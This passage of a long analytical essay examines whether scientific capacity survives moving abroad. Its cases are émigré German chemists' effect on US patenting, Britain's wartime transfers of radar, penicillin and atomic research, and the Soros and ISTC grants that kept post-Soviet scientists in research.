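A field counted as an émigré field if any émigré patented in it by 1970, so a field that was booming for other reasons had more chances to qualify. The émigrés' fields were also about four years younger on average than the others, and young fields may grow faster. The instrument behind the 71% estimate avoids both problems because it uses the dismissed chemists' fields from before 1933. Later growth could not change which fields those were, and they were almost exactly as old as the rest.

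Established American inventors did not contribute to the increase. Moser and colleagues identified 210,410 Americans who had patented in these branches of chemistry before 1933. Those who specialised in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent than those who worked in other fields. Established American mathematicians likewise published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s.

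The growth came from newcomers. Before 1933, about 116 Americans a year took out their first patent in each of the émigrés' fields, compared with 175 in other fields. Afterwards, the number rose to 179 in the émigrés' fields and fell to 163 in the others. With the same adjustments as before, the increase in entrants was 35%, and about three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 fields. According to *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), NBER's summary of the study, the émigré professors trained younger American scientists, who then trained others in the same methods.

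America's gain, like Germany's loss, came largely through new entrants to the field, while established scientists in both countries carried on roughly as before. This may be why the American increase peaked only in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the émigrés were near or past retirement.

### How much of this was due to the émigrés?

The estimated gain is surprisingly large for so few people. The émigré chemists in America held only 157 American patents between them, but the estimate of 75 extra patents a year in each of 60 fields from 1933 to 1970 adds up to roughly 170,000, with some patents counted in more than one field.

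Moser and colleagues looked for people who might have spread the émigrés' knowledge. They found 47 inventors who had shared a patent with an émigré. These co-inventors obtained eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them solely in the émigrés' fields. Another 154 people had shared a patent with one of the co-inventors. Together, the two groups obtained about 2,200 patents, little more than 1% of the 170,000.

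The émigrés' known collaborators therefore cannot account for most of the increase. Some of the rest may have come from students who never shared a patent with their professor, or from chemists who read the émigrés' papers. Other refugees probably helped too. At least 34 younger German chemists who had not yet held a faculty post moved to the United States, and those who patented there worked in some of the same fields as the professors. But part of the increase might have happened without any of them. That possibility fits the weaker results that Moser and colleagues get when they allow for each field's earlier trend.

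Some of the newcomers may also have chosen the émigrés' fields over other branches of chemistry. The number of first-time inventors entering each of the émigrés' fields rose from 92 to 112 a year, while in the comparison fields it fell from 144 to 109. If the émigrés drew young chemists away from the comparison fields, the method counts each of these chemists twice, as a gain to one group and a loss to the other. Moser and colleagues argue that total invention rose, because most of the newcomers had never patented before. They also found that established inventors did not start switching between the two groups of fields after 1933. But neither point shows what young chemists would have worked on if the émigrés had never come.

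The émigrés probably increased American invention in their fields. Growth was greatest where they patented most, and the instrumental-variable estimate also shows an increase. However, neither 31% nor 71% is a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

### Physics, Britain and Turkey

Chemistry suits a patent study because chemists patent so much of what they invent. But the dismissed scientists had their smallest share of Germany's citations in chemistry. When Waldinger weighted papers by citations, he also found that the damage to German departments was smallest and least persistent in chemistry. America may have gained more in physics and mathematics.

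Patents and journal articles cannot measure everything the refugees contributed, most obviously their secret work on the American atomic bomb. Moser and colleagues place Eugene Wigner, John von Neumann, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe at the core of the Manhattan Project. Von Neumann was also the most cited mathematician in Waldinger's German data.

The American result does not apply directly to other countries. Britain took in as many of the dismissed chemists as the United States did, and it may have had the better choice of them, because it was closer to Germany and because Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent. Arnold Weissberger joined Kodak in Rochester, New York, only after failing to find a university post in Britain. American employers also turned good people away. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, whom some regard as the father of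 modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. However, the chemists who reached America were 45 years old on average in 1933, compared with 49 for the other dismissed chemists, so they had more years left to train students.

Only five of the dismissed chemists worked in Turkey, too few for a comparison like the American one. Turkey took in more exiles in other subjects, but many soon left. If the lasting benefit comes from students, a country that hosts an émigré for only a few years probably keeps much less of it.

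### Did science as a whole gain?

America's gain might have been smaller than Germany's loss, but the two are hard to compare because one is measured in patents and the other in journal articles, and the American figure covers only one subject.

Waldinger attributes about 9,600 missing papers to the dismissals, but the dismissed scientists themselves produced only 1,181. Even if all of them had found laboratories abroad and worked at full speed, their own papers would have replaced about an eighth of what the German departments lost. The rest would have had to come from people they taught or inspired in their new countries who would otherwise have done less valuable research or none. An American who would have become an equally good chemist without an émigré professor adds very little to the world's science, but still appears as a gain in the patent data.

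## Can a whole research programme move to another country?

Moving a whole research programme abroad should keep its team, and so its tacit knowledge, together. Britain tried something like this three times in the Second World War, when the threat came from German bombers and a possible invasion, not from its own government. In 1940 it gave the United States a radar device. In 1941 two Oxford scientists took a method of making penicillin to the United States, and from late 1942 a team of nuclear physicists moved from Cambridge to Montreal. Only the physicists moved a whole programme, and they had by far the most trouble.

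### Radar: a device and the knowledge behind it

Radar finds aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes. Shorter waves need smaller aerials, which can fit inside an aircraft, but existing transmitters were too weak at short wavelengths. In early 1940 John Randall and Henry Boot of Birmingham University solved this with the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube in which a magnet makes electrons circle past cavities in a metal block, producing strong oscillations. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019) reports that the device produced kilowatts of power at microwave frequencies, and that inventors in France, Russia and Japan had built earlier versions but nobody had developed them further.

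Britain could not exploit the magnetron alone. Evanson writes in *The Tizard Mission* that air raids and dwindling resources kept the country from turning its research into equipment on the scale the war required. Henry Tizard, a physicist who had overseen Britain's early radar work, advised Churchill to offer the Americans secret technology in return for industrial help. Brittain (1985) writes in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* that the government hesitated at first because it feared the design would reach German intelligence.

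Tizard's team of seven was in Washington by 12 September 1940. A week later, as WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) recounts, some of them described the magnetron to Alfred Loomis at the Wardman Park Hotel. Loomis, a banker turned physicist, led the American government's committee on microwaves. The magnetron was a microwave source powerful enough for the committee's needs, and according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the committee had already looked for one and found none.

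American engineers then X-rayed the British magnetron and found eight cavities where the drawings showed six. They cabled its makers at the General Electric Company in Wembley. An engineer there remembered that he had varied the number of cavities among the twelve prototypes and that nobody had had time to correct the drawings. Collins later found this kind of detail missing from written accounts of lasers. The Americans could clear up the discrepancy because they could ask the people who had built the device.

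Within about three weeks the two sides had planned a joint research programme. MIT's president, Karl Compton, was reluctant to host it, but Loomis's committee persuaded him. MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT* reports that Loomis provided the first money himself. The organisers recruited the core staff at a nuclear physics conference that MIT happened to be holding that autumn. They called the new laboratory the Radiation Laboratory to suggest that it did harmless nuclear research. By December it had a crude radar on an MIT roof. In 1945 the laboratory employed 3,500 people, or more than 4,000 by MIT News' count, and spent almost $4 million a month. It developed over 100 radar systems, and industry built $1.5 billion worth of equipment from its designs.

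MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the Radiation Laboratory, credits airborne radar with turning the war against German submarines in the Allies' favour. The submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 combined, when aircraft with the new radar destroyed 25 submarines. The comparison overstates radar's effect, since the Allies also had better codebreaking and more escorts by then.

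Britain lost little scientific capacity in the transfer. It still had the magnetron's design and its own radar scientists. Those scientists had received a magnetron only about six weeks before the mission, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. British radar was ahead in most respects, but the mission learned that some American equipment was better.

### Montreal: a team without materials

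Britain's atomic bomb project, codenamed Tube Alloys, was harder to share. At Cambridge, Hans von Halban led a group trying to build a reactor that would turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Such a reactor needs a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Halban wanted to use heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. He and his colleague Lew Kowarski had fled France in 1940 with most of the world's supply. This was less than 200 kilograms, and a reactor needed tons, according to Nuclear Heritage's *The Establishment of the Montreal Laboratories and the Evolution to Chalk River*.

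Britain had its best chance of a partnership in 1941. That July, a British report concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, then proposed a joint effort. But the British thought their own project was superior, according to historian Robert Norris's *Racing for the Bomb*. By the time Britain wanted to move the Cambridge group to the United States, in 1942, the American project had overtaken Britain's.

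The Americans refused to host the group. Many of its senior members were refugees from countries under German occupation, and American officials feared that the Nazis could put pressure on their relatives, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Canada*. The Americans also distrusted the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company that would compete with American ones after the war. The worry about refugees was somewhat inconsistent, since the American project also employed émigré physicists.

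Britain turned to Canada instead. The Canadian minister for munitions, C. D. Howe, approved a joint laboratory in August 1942. Britain would pay its own scientists, and Canada would cover the other costs. Halban arrived that autumn, and the first group of scientists followed from England in December. They worked in an old house belonging to McGill University for about three months, then moved into an unused wing of the University of Montreal. The staff grew to over 300, about half of them Canadian.

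Canada mined uranium and could produce heavy water, but this did not help the laboratory, because the United States had already signed contracts for the entire supply. That included the output of a heavy-water plant in British Columbia, which the Americans had commissioned in the summer of 1942 for $2.5 million. The heavy water that Halban had saved from the Germans reached Montreal in April 1943, but it was far too little for a reactor.

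Conant wanted to restrict British access further. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses a December 1942 letter in which he told Bush that the only reason to share secrets was to help win the war. Britain was not producing plutonium, so telling the British how to make it would not help. If Canada retaliated, he thought, losing its heavy water would be a nuisance, but losing its uranium would be more serious until the United States was sure of its own supply. Canada therefore had some bargaining power, but in early 1943 the Americans still stopped sending Montreal copies of their reports, while demanding that it pass its promising results to Du Pont, the company leading American heavy-water work. For months it was unclear whether the rest of the Cambridge group would come at all.

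### The Quebec Agreement and its limits

Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and they signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Canada did not sign it, but Howe got a seat on the Combined Policy Committee, which would supervise the work and allocate scarce materials. The full text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), commits the two countries not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it.

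The rules on exchanging information were much weaker than they first appeared. Scientists working on the same part of the field would share their research fully, but information on building and running large plants would be shared only under "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee had to approve. Norris argues that this wording let General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, withhold whatever he wanted. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, but almost none saw the plutonium plant at Hanford. Britain also agreed to let the American president decide what commercial benefits it could take from atomic energy after the war.

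In April 1944 the committee finally approved a heavy-water reactor in Canada and promised Montreal the information it needed to design one. Groves insisted that Halban and the other scientists who were not British subjects leave, and that the British physicist John Cockcroft take over as director. Kowarski, who was not a British subject either, still went on to lead the construction of the project's first reactor. The citizenship rule also did not address the actual danger, since Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging atomic spy, reached Los Alamos as a member of the official British delegation.

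The Canadian project moved to a new site at Chalk River, Ontario. Its small test reactor, ZEEP, started up there on 5 September 1945, after Japan had surrendered, and was the first reactor to operate outside the United States. A group in Chicago had started up a heavy-water reactor sixteen months earlier, though that group had begun with better access to materials. A larger Canadian reactor, NRX, followed in 1947, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

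The written promises Britain received about the post-war period turned out to be worth little. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, including for commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides chose to end it. But when Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

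In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, then disagreed about what the promise meant. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic projects at home during the war and was now entitled to information for building its own plants. Truman replied that he had promised only to share basic science. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most technical cooperation.

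Britain's uranium supply later helped it regain a small part of its information exchange with the United States. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, so Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the Americans ran short. The Americans reopened talks in late 1947, mainly to get more ore. The resulting arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and gave the Americans most of the supply. The two countries also agreed to exchange information in nine areas as far as their laws allowed.

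### Penicillin: a method that needed factories

Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, the two scientists from Oxford, found partners much more easily. Florey and Ernst Chain, a biochemist who had left Nazi Germany, had turned Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin into a working drug, but could make only tiny amounts. Heatley grew the mould in bedpans and biscuit tins. The team's first patient, a policeman with a severe infection, began to recover in February 1941, but died after the penicillin ran out.

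Foreign money had supported the work from early on. The University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* reports that Britain's Medical Research Council could spare only £25, while the Rockefeller Foundation gave £1,500 for a year. The foundation also supported Florey and Heatley's journey to the United States in the summer of 1941, after Florey concluded that British chemical companies were too busy with war work to produce penicillin on a large scale.

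An American government scientist sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Kenneth Raper, who worked there, recalled in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ken Raper recalls wartime penicillin research* (2017) that the laboratory was chosen because its staff had experience growing other moulds. Work began the day after the visitors arrived. Andrew Moyer of the Peoria laboratory, with Heatley's help, replaced part of the Oxford recipe with corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making corn starch. By 26 November they had raised the yield tenfold, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service.

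The Oxford team had grown its mould on the surface of a liquid, which takes up a lot of space. Growing it throughout a deep tank would be more efficient, but the Oxford mould produced almost no penicillin that way. Raper's group searched for strains that could grow in tanks, and the best came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market. American companies already knew how to grow moulds on an industrial scale. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that Pfizer had used one to make citric acid since 1919.

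Heatley stayed in Peoria for six months and then spent several more at the drug company Merck, where he introduced the Oxford method of measuring penicillin's strength. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* says the method soon became standard across the industry. One experienced person was enough to pass it on, partly because his hosts already had many of the skills it required.

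According to the American Chemical Society, American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and over 6,800 billion in 1945. Mailer and Mason, in *Penicillin*, give 231 billion for 1943, but the lower figure is more plausible. Time's *Science* reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as many as a year earlier. If output grew by a constant percentage each month between those dates, the total for 1943 would be below 30 billion. Mailer and Mason say that a single infection could take 2 million units or more. At that dose, the lower 1943 figure would have treated at most about 10,500 patients, and the 1945 output about 3.4 million.

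The visit accounts for only part of this growth. Merck, Squibb and Lilly had done some penicillin research before Florey arrived, and the government later gave 21 companies priority for building materials. But Merck's head had doubted that anyone could make enough penicillin until he heard the results from Peoria, where work began with the mould and method that Florey and Heatley had brought.

### Why the outcomes differed

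| Condition | Radar | Atomic research | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources in American hands | Factories | Uranium and heavy water | Fermentation plants and expertise |
| Did the Americans need the visitors? | Yes, for the magnetron | Much less by late 1942 | Yes, for the mould and method |
| Work in Britain | Continued | Largely given up, according to Attlee | Continued |
| Terms | British secrets for help with production | Quebec Agreement, signed after the move | Companies reported progress to a government committee |

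Britain depended on scarce American resources in all three cases, so American control of them cannot explain the difference by itself. With radar and penicillin, the Americans wanted to use their factories for what the British had brought. But the Montreal team needed the same uranium and heavy water as a rival American group, so any it received would have left less for that group.

Written terms did not protect the British either. The atomic programme had the most formal agreement but worked worst, probably because governments negotiate detailed terms when they do not trust each other. Britain might also have secured better terms in 1941. By the time it signed, it had started moving its team and the Americans no longer needed its help, so it had little left to bargain with.

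Continuing the work at home mattered most once the partner stopped sharing. British radar scientists and the Oxford penicillin team could carry on without American permission, but Britain had to rebuild its atomic programme after 1945 with little American help. These are only three cases, from the same two allies in one war, so they cannot show how much each condition mattered.

### Did Britain keep its capacity or give it away?

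Many people in Britain came to believe that their country had given penicillin away. Critics blamed Florey for handing it to the Americans, and Moyer took out American patents on the process he had developed in Peoria. American pharmacies could sell penicillin freely from March 1945, fifteen months before the British public could buy it on prescription. After the war most British manufacturers adopted the American deep-tank method. Britain's radar secrets also helped build up American research. MIT set up a permanent electronics laboratory with equipment from the Radiation Laboratory, and many former Radiation Laboratory staff later joined Lincoln Laboratory.

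But Britain could not have developed these inventions on the same scale by keeping them secret. *Alexander Fleming*, a medical history, says that air raids and shortages of workers and materials held back British penicillin production. Florey said in 1949 that without American companies there would not have been enough penicillin for all the severe casualties of the Normandy landings. Oxford also kept its research team. Chain and Edward Abraham went on studying penicillin's structure with the crystallographer Dorothy Hodgkin, and a donation from the carmaker Lord Nuffield paid for three new research fellowships.

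Britain therefore kept most of its scientific capacity in radar and penicillin, and gave up an industrial lead that it lacked the factories to use during the war. There is a stronger case that it gave away capacity in atomic research, because it had cut back its work at home and relied on promises that the United States later interpreted narrowly. But this loss was not permanent. According to a historian of the Montreal laboratory interviewed for University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* (2021), many of its British and French scientists went home and played important roles in their countries' civilian and military nuclear programmes.

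Canada gained the most from the Montreal move. It kept the Chalk River site, the reactors and the Canadians who had trained there, and later developed its own type of nuclear power station, the CANDU. In 2009 Chalk River supplied at least 40% of the world's radioactive isotopes for medical imaging. The science historian Yves Gingras doubts that Canada would have had a major nuclear industry without the chance events of the war.

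## Can scientists be kept at work where they are when their state collapses?

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had far more scientists than other countries could absorb. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) reports that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 26.6% of the world's scientists and engineers in 1988, slightly more than North America. The new governments could no longer pay their scientists properly, but unlike Germany in 1933, they did not ban them from working, so grants could support them where they were. American food aid had set a precedent by keeping many Russian scientists alive during the famine of 1921–23.

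### Institutes without money

The Academy of Sciences carried out most Soviet basic research in a network of several hundred institutes. *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the central government funded the Academy through block grants and that scientists had no competitive grants to apply for. When that government collapsed, they had no other source of funding. Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. The average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month, and some scientists told Ganguli that they had earned as little as $7. Others went unpaid for months. Laboratories ran out of supplies, and their water and telephones worked only intermittently.

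Many leading scientists took posts in the United States and Europe, and thousands of others left science altogether, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002). Ganguli cites Russian government estimates that between 1991 and 1993 the number of researchers fell by 35% in higher education and 31% in industrial science, but by only 6.5% in the Academy. Much of the damage to the Academy did not show in its headcount. A Russian scientist who started as an intern in 2005 recalls in The Moscow Times' *How 2022 Wiped Out a Decade of Progress in Russian Science* (2023) that even then only professors and senior researchers could live on their pay, and everyone else had a second job.

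Western governments worried more about weapons than about lost physics papers. Some Soviet scientists knew how to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they were now poor and free to travel. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. About 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons organisation emigrated, and nobody knew how many of them had gone to countries that wanted such weapons.

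Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson 2000).

### How the programmes chose people and paid them

The financier George Soros was the first to act, promising $100 million over two years in December 1992 and creating the International Science Foundation. He wanted to get money to scientists quickly, so the foundation replaced expert review with a simple rule. Any basic scientist with at least three papers since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals could have $500, about a year's salary. Applicants had to sign a statement that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year. Nobody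 checked afterwards what they did with the money. The first payments went out four months after the announcement.

In a 2011 draft, Ganguli counts more than 26,000 of these grants, which would have cost about $13 million. The foundation gave a further $1,000 to each of about 2,000 top scientists to share among their teams. It ranked the applicants by the impact factors of the journals they had published in, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles. To prevent corruption, it barred the winners from giving any of the money to their bosses or close relatives.

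The foundation then introduced peer review, which Soviet science had never used to award grants. More than 200 American and European scientists helped judge the applications. Webb reported in *Societies Aid in Large-Scale Effort to Support Russian Science* that the foundation planned to fund about 900 projects, or 10% to 20% of the proposals, for a total of $45–50 million. The average project would get at least $50,000, a hundred times the emergency grant. By 1997 the foundation had run nine programmes and reportedly spent more than $250 million.

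The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow was an intergovernmental programme for weapons scientists. US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced it in February 1992. The Russian parliament was not prepared to ratify the agreement, so the centre opened on a provisional basis in 1994 and operated that way for as long as Russia was a member, according to its first executive director (Schweitzer, 2012). Russian institutes proposed civilian research projects, and a board of officials from the member governments decided which to fund. The centre could not fund weapons work. Its projects included tracking space debris and looking for an Ebola vaccine.

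By 2001 the centre had a budget of more than $70 million a year, and Schweitzer says that over 30,000 former weapons scientists took part in its work. According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*, the United States and the European Union each paid about a third, and Canada, Norway, Japan and South Korea paid the rest. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says that the centre had allocated a total of $836 million by then, but ISTC's *Fact Sheet* claims that Russia alone had benefited from about $1.5 billion by 2015. Five more years at the 2001 rate would add only about $350 million, so the two figures must count different things.

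The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, in Kiev, closely followed the model of the Moscow centre. The US State Department managed US participation in both centres, which paid for research so that scientists would not sell their knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). In 1994 the US Department of Energy started the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which was supposed to move weapons scientists into private-sector jobs. The European fund INTAS, based in Brussels, paid for joint projects between Russian and Western laboratories. Such projects also helped in a way nobody had planned, because a Russian scientist could save enough from a short visit abroad to live on for months at home.

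### Did the Soros grants keep people in science?

Scientists who win grants usually publish more than those who don't, but they might have done so without the money. The foundation's rule let Ganguli avoid this problem. For example, two physicists in Moscow might each have published two papers in 1992. If one had published her previous paper in 1988, she had three qualifying papers and could get the $500, while the other could not if he had published his in 1987. The two are otherwise much alike, and neither could have known in 1987 that the date would matter.

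This method, called regression discontinuity, tests for a jump in outcomes at a cut-off, where nothing but eligibility should change. Ganguli found that scientists on either side of the cut-off had similar earlier publications, fields and career lengths, though the eligible ones were slightly more likely to live in Russia.

Many eligible scientists never applied. Only 26% of those just above the cut-off appear on the foundation's list of recipients, along with 11% of those just below it, mostly because of errors in matching names and publication records. The effect of a grant therefore has to be scaled up. In 1998–2002, 55.4% of the scientists just above the cut-off published at least one paper, compared with 49.5% of those just below. If the whole difference came from the extra 14.8% who received grants, the effect of a grant on those people was

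5.9 / 0.148 ≈ 40 percentage points

Ganguli's own estimate, which also uses scientists further from the cut-off, is 41 points. The table gives her main results, where "no clear effect" means chance could easily explain the estimate.

| Outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of a grant, all scientists | Outside Moscow | In Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
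| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | +3.6 | No clear effect |
| Published at all, 1994–97 | 60% | No clear effect | +38 points | No clear effect |
| Published at all, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +62 points | No clear effect |
| Emigrated, among those still publishing | 10% | No clear effect | No clear effect | −32 points |

Some of these effects are too large to take literally. Adding 62 points to a base of about 50% gives more than 100%, and emigration cannot fall by 32 points if only about 10% of people emigrate. The base rates cover all scientists just below the cut-off, so the rates in Moscow and elsewhere may differ, but probably not by enough to make these effects possible. Scaling up also multiplies any error. If the name matching missed some real recipients, the true difference in grant receipt was larger than 14.8 points, and the effect of each grant was smaller than estimated.

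A more cautious estimate compares everyone just above the cut-off with everyone just below it, regardless of who received the money. By this measure, eligible scientists published about 20% more papers a year after 1993, and about 37% more outside Moscow. The evidence that the grants increased publications is therefore fairly convincing. The journal version of the study, Ganguli (2017), also concludes that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and kept people in science.

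The same cautious comparison gives a value for r in the break-even test. Of the scientists just below the cut-off, 50.5% published nothing in 1998–2002, compared with 44.6% of those just above it. Offering grants to those just above the cut-off therefore prevented about 12% of these departures (5.9 / 50.5), even though most of the eligible scientists apparently never took the money. Ganguli estimates that the foundation spent only about $100 for each additional paper.

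It is less clear why $500 in 1993 would affect whether someone published in 2000. Ganguli suggests that the money may have kept scientists in research until the economy improved, or that winning a grant may have made them expect more. One chemist wrote to Soros that the grant would make it possible to "survive at least during a year in science". The weaker results in Moscow fit the first explanation, because scientists there had better-paid alternatives and more chances of other funding, so $500 made less difference.

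The team grants had a different effect on emigration. Ganguli matched each winner with a similar scientist who had scored slightly lower, and found that the winners published about 8% more but were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. A productive team may have helped its leader get a job abroad. The winners' junior co-authors were 12 percentage points more likely to still be publishing in 1994–97, but this difference had disappeared by 1998–2002. That result comes from only 456 people, and Ganguli had to guess who was on each team because she did not have the members' names.

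The study covers basic scientists, and its main results apply to those with about three qualifying papers in six years. A scientist with thirty papers probably had other sources of support. The study also counts anyone who stopped publishing in journals in the Web of Science database as a departure, even if they kept teaching.

### Did grants stop weapons scientists from selling their skills?

In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Ball, a security analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). In her lecture on the survey, Ball gave the share as 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not. Half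 the respondents had received a grant, so these figures should average 18.5%, but Ball gave 21% for the whole sample and did not explain the difference in the lecture.

Ball concluded that "the programs work", but this comparison is much weaker than Ganguli's because nobody assigned the grants by a rule that separated otherwise similar people. Scientists with Western grants may have been better known abroad, and so had less reason to consider Iran, or they may have liked the West more. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the survey, reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to work in these countries. If grants merely identified the best scientists, Russian grants should have shown a similar pattern, so this result counts against the first explanation. It does not rule out that scientists with Western grants liked the West more.

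The survey also missed some of the most important people, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, which included the nuclear weapons laboratories. Respondents who had worked on weapons at other institutes were as willing to go as the others. The State Department funded the survey through the Moscow centre's programme to evaluate its own grants, so the department had an interest in the result.

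Saying that one would consider a job in Iran is also very different from taking one. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets by 2000, though tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. This may understate the sales, since Schweitzer had run the Moscow centre and successful sales would probably have stayed secret. Even a reliable average would not settle the matter, because one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, as the National Academies point out. If a fifth of 30,000 scientists had been willing to consider a job in Iran at the start, halving that share would still leave 3,000. Grants meant to preserve scientific capacity don't have this problem, because keeping half of the scientists who would otherwise have left is a success.

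### What happened where the emigrants went

Close to 10,000 Russian scientists moved to the United States, according to estimates from the 2000 census that Ganguli (2014) cites. They brought ideas with them, and American researchers began to cite Soviet-era work more often. But they also competed with American mathematicians.

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's summary (2012) of a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from American mathematics and was strong in different fields, so some American mathematicians suddenly faced many expert rivals while others faced few. Borjas and Doran compared the two groups before and after 1992 in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*.

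American mathematicians in the fields where the Soviets were strong published less. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the loss was 0.13 papers a year per person, relative to Americans in non-Soviet fields. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, that adds up to 2.2 papers, a third of an average American mathematician's output. Americans in the Soviet-style fields were also more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The Soviet mathematicians' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

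In the 1930s, by contrast, American patenting grew in the fields that émigré chemists entered. The most likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians compete for university posts and pages in leading journals, and the number of these grows little when more good mathematicians arrive. A department that hires a Russian usually can't also hire the American who was its second choice. Chemists could work in a growing industry, which could hire more of them as they invented more, and the Patent Office didn't limit the number of patents it granted.

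The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the growth that Moser, Voena and Waldinger found came from newcomers rather than established inventors and took about twenty years to peak. Borjas and Doran's main result covers only mathematicians who were already active before the Soviets came, and their data end after 17 years. Students of the Soviet émigrés may have increased American mathematical output later.

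### After the grants stopped

The effect of the $500 grants on publications peaked in 1999–2000 and had faded by 2005–06, though there are signs of a small effect after that. The in-place grants helped keep some scientists in the field until Russian science recovered, but foreign money did not drive that recovery. The scientist who started in 2005 says that a decade later, state grants funded by oil and gas revenue had made research well paid, and qualified people were returning to it. Russian science lost much of that recovery after 2022.

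The Moscow centre stayed open after the crisis had passed, partly because it worked and so was hard to close. Schweitzer had expected it to last ten years. By 2006 Russian officials were losing interest, and some called it a competitor to their own programmes. President Dmitry Medvedev decreed on 11 August 2010 that Russia would leave, and the Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The centre moved to Astana in Kazakhstan and now works in many other countries.

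Russia's ambassador in Washington said in 2011 that the centre had accomplished its mission. Security was probably a reason too, since Russia's security service had long worried that scientists on joint projects would reveal state secrets. Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was that nobody in the Russian government wanted responsibility for the centre. The centre's patron, the state nuclear company Rosatom, had become more interested in business. The Russian government later accused the centre of helping to develop biological weapons. The centre denies this and points out that Russia had approved the projects in question.

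Some American critics thought the money had done more for Russia's weapons institutes than for American security. Digges (2008) reported that congressional auditors had found that much of the Department of Energy's aid went to scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Laboratory officials told the auditors that foreign grants had helped them recruit staff and keep key people from moving to the West. Some of the institutes were also working on Iran's civilian nuclear power station. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said the Moscow centre had probably undone any good it had done "by supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes".

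The auditors' findings count against a programme meant to reduce the threat from weapons, but recruiting young scientists and keeping experienced ones is what a grant should do to preserve scientific capacity. Donors who fund in-place grants from security budgets will eventually have to justify them by security results, however much science the grants save.

A related objection is that foreign money let the institutes avoid reform. In the first two years after the collapse, the Academy kept almost all its researchers on low salaries when it could have kept fewer and paid them better, and outside grants made the low pay easier to tolerate. This objection applies more to the Moscow centre's projects, which came through the institutes, than to Soros's grants, which the foundation awarded on each scientist's own record. The donors also changed how Russian scientists thought about funding. *Scientists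 in a Changed Institutional Environment* reports that most of the scientists Ball and Gerber surveyed had come to view competitive grants and other new arrangements favourably. It is harder to say whether the institutes would have reformed without the aid, because Ganguli, Ball and Gerber all compared individual scientists, and their results cannot show how foreign money affected the institutes.

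## Can a university move to another country?

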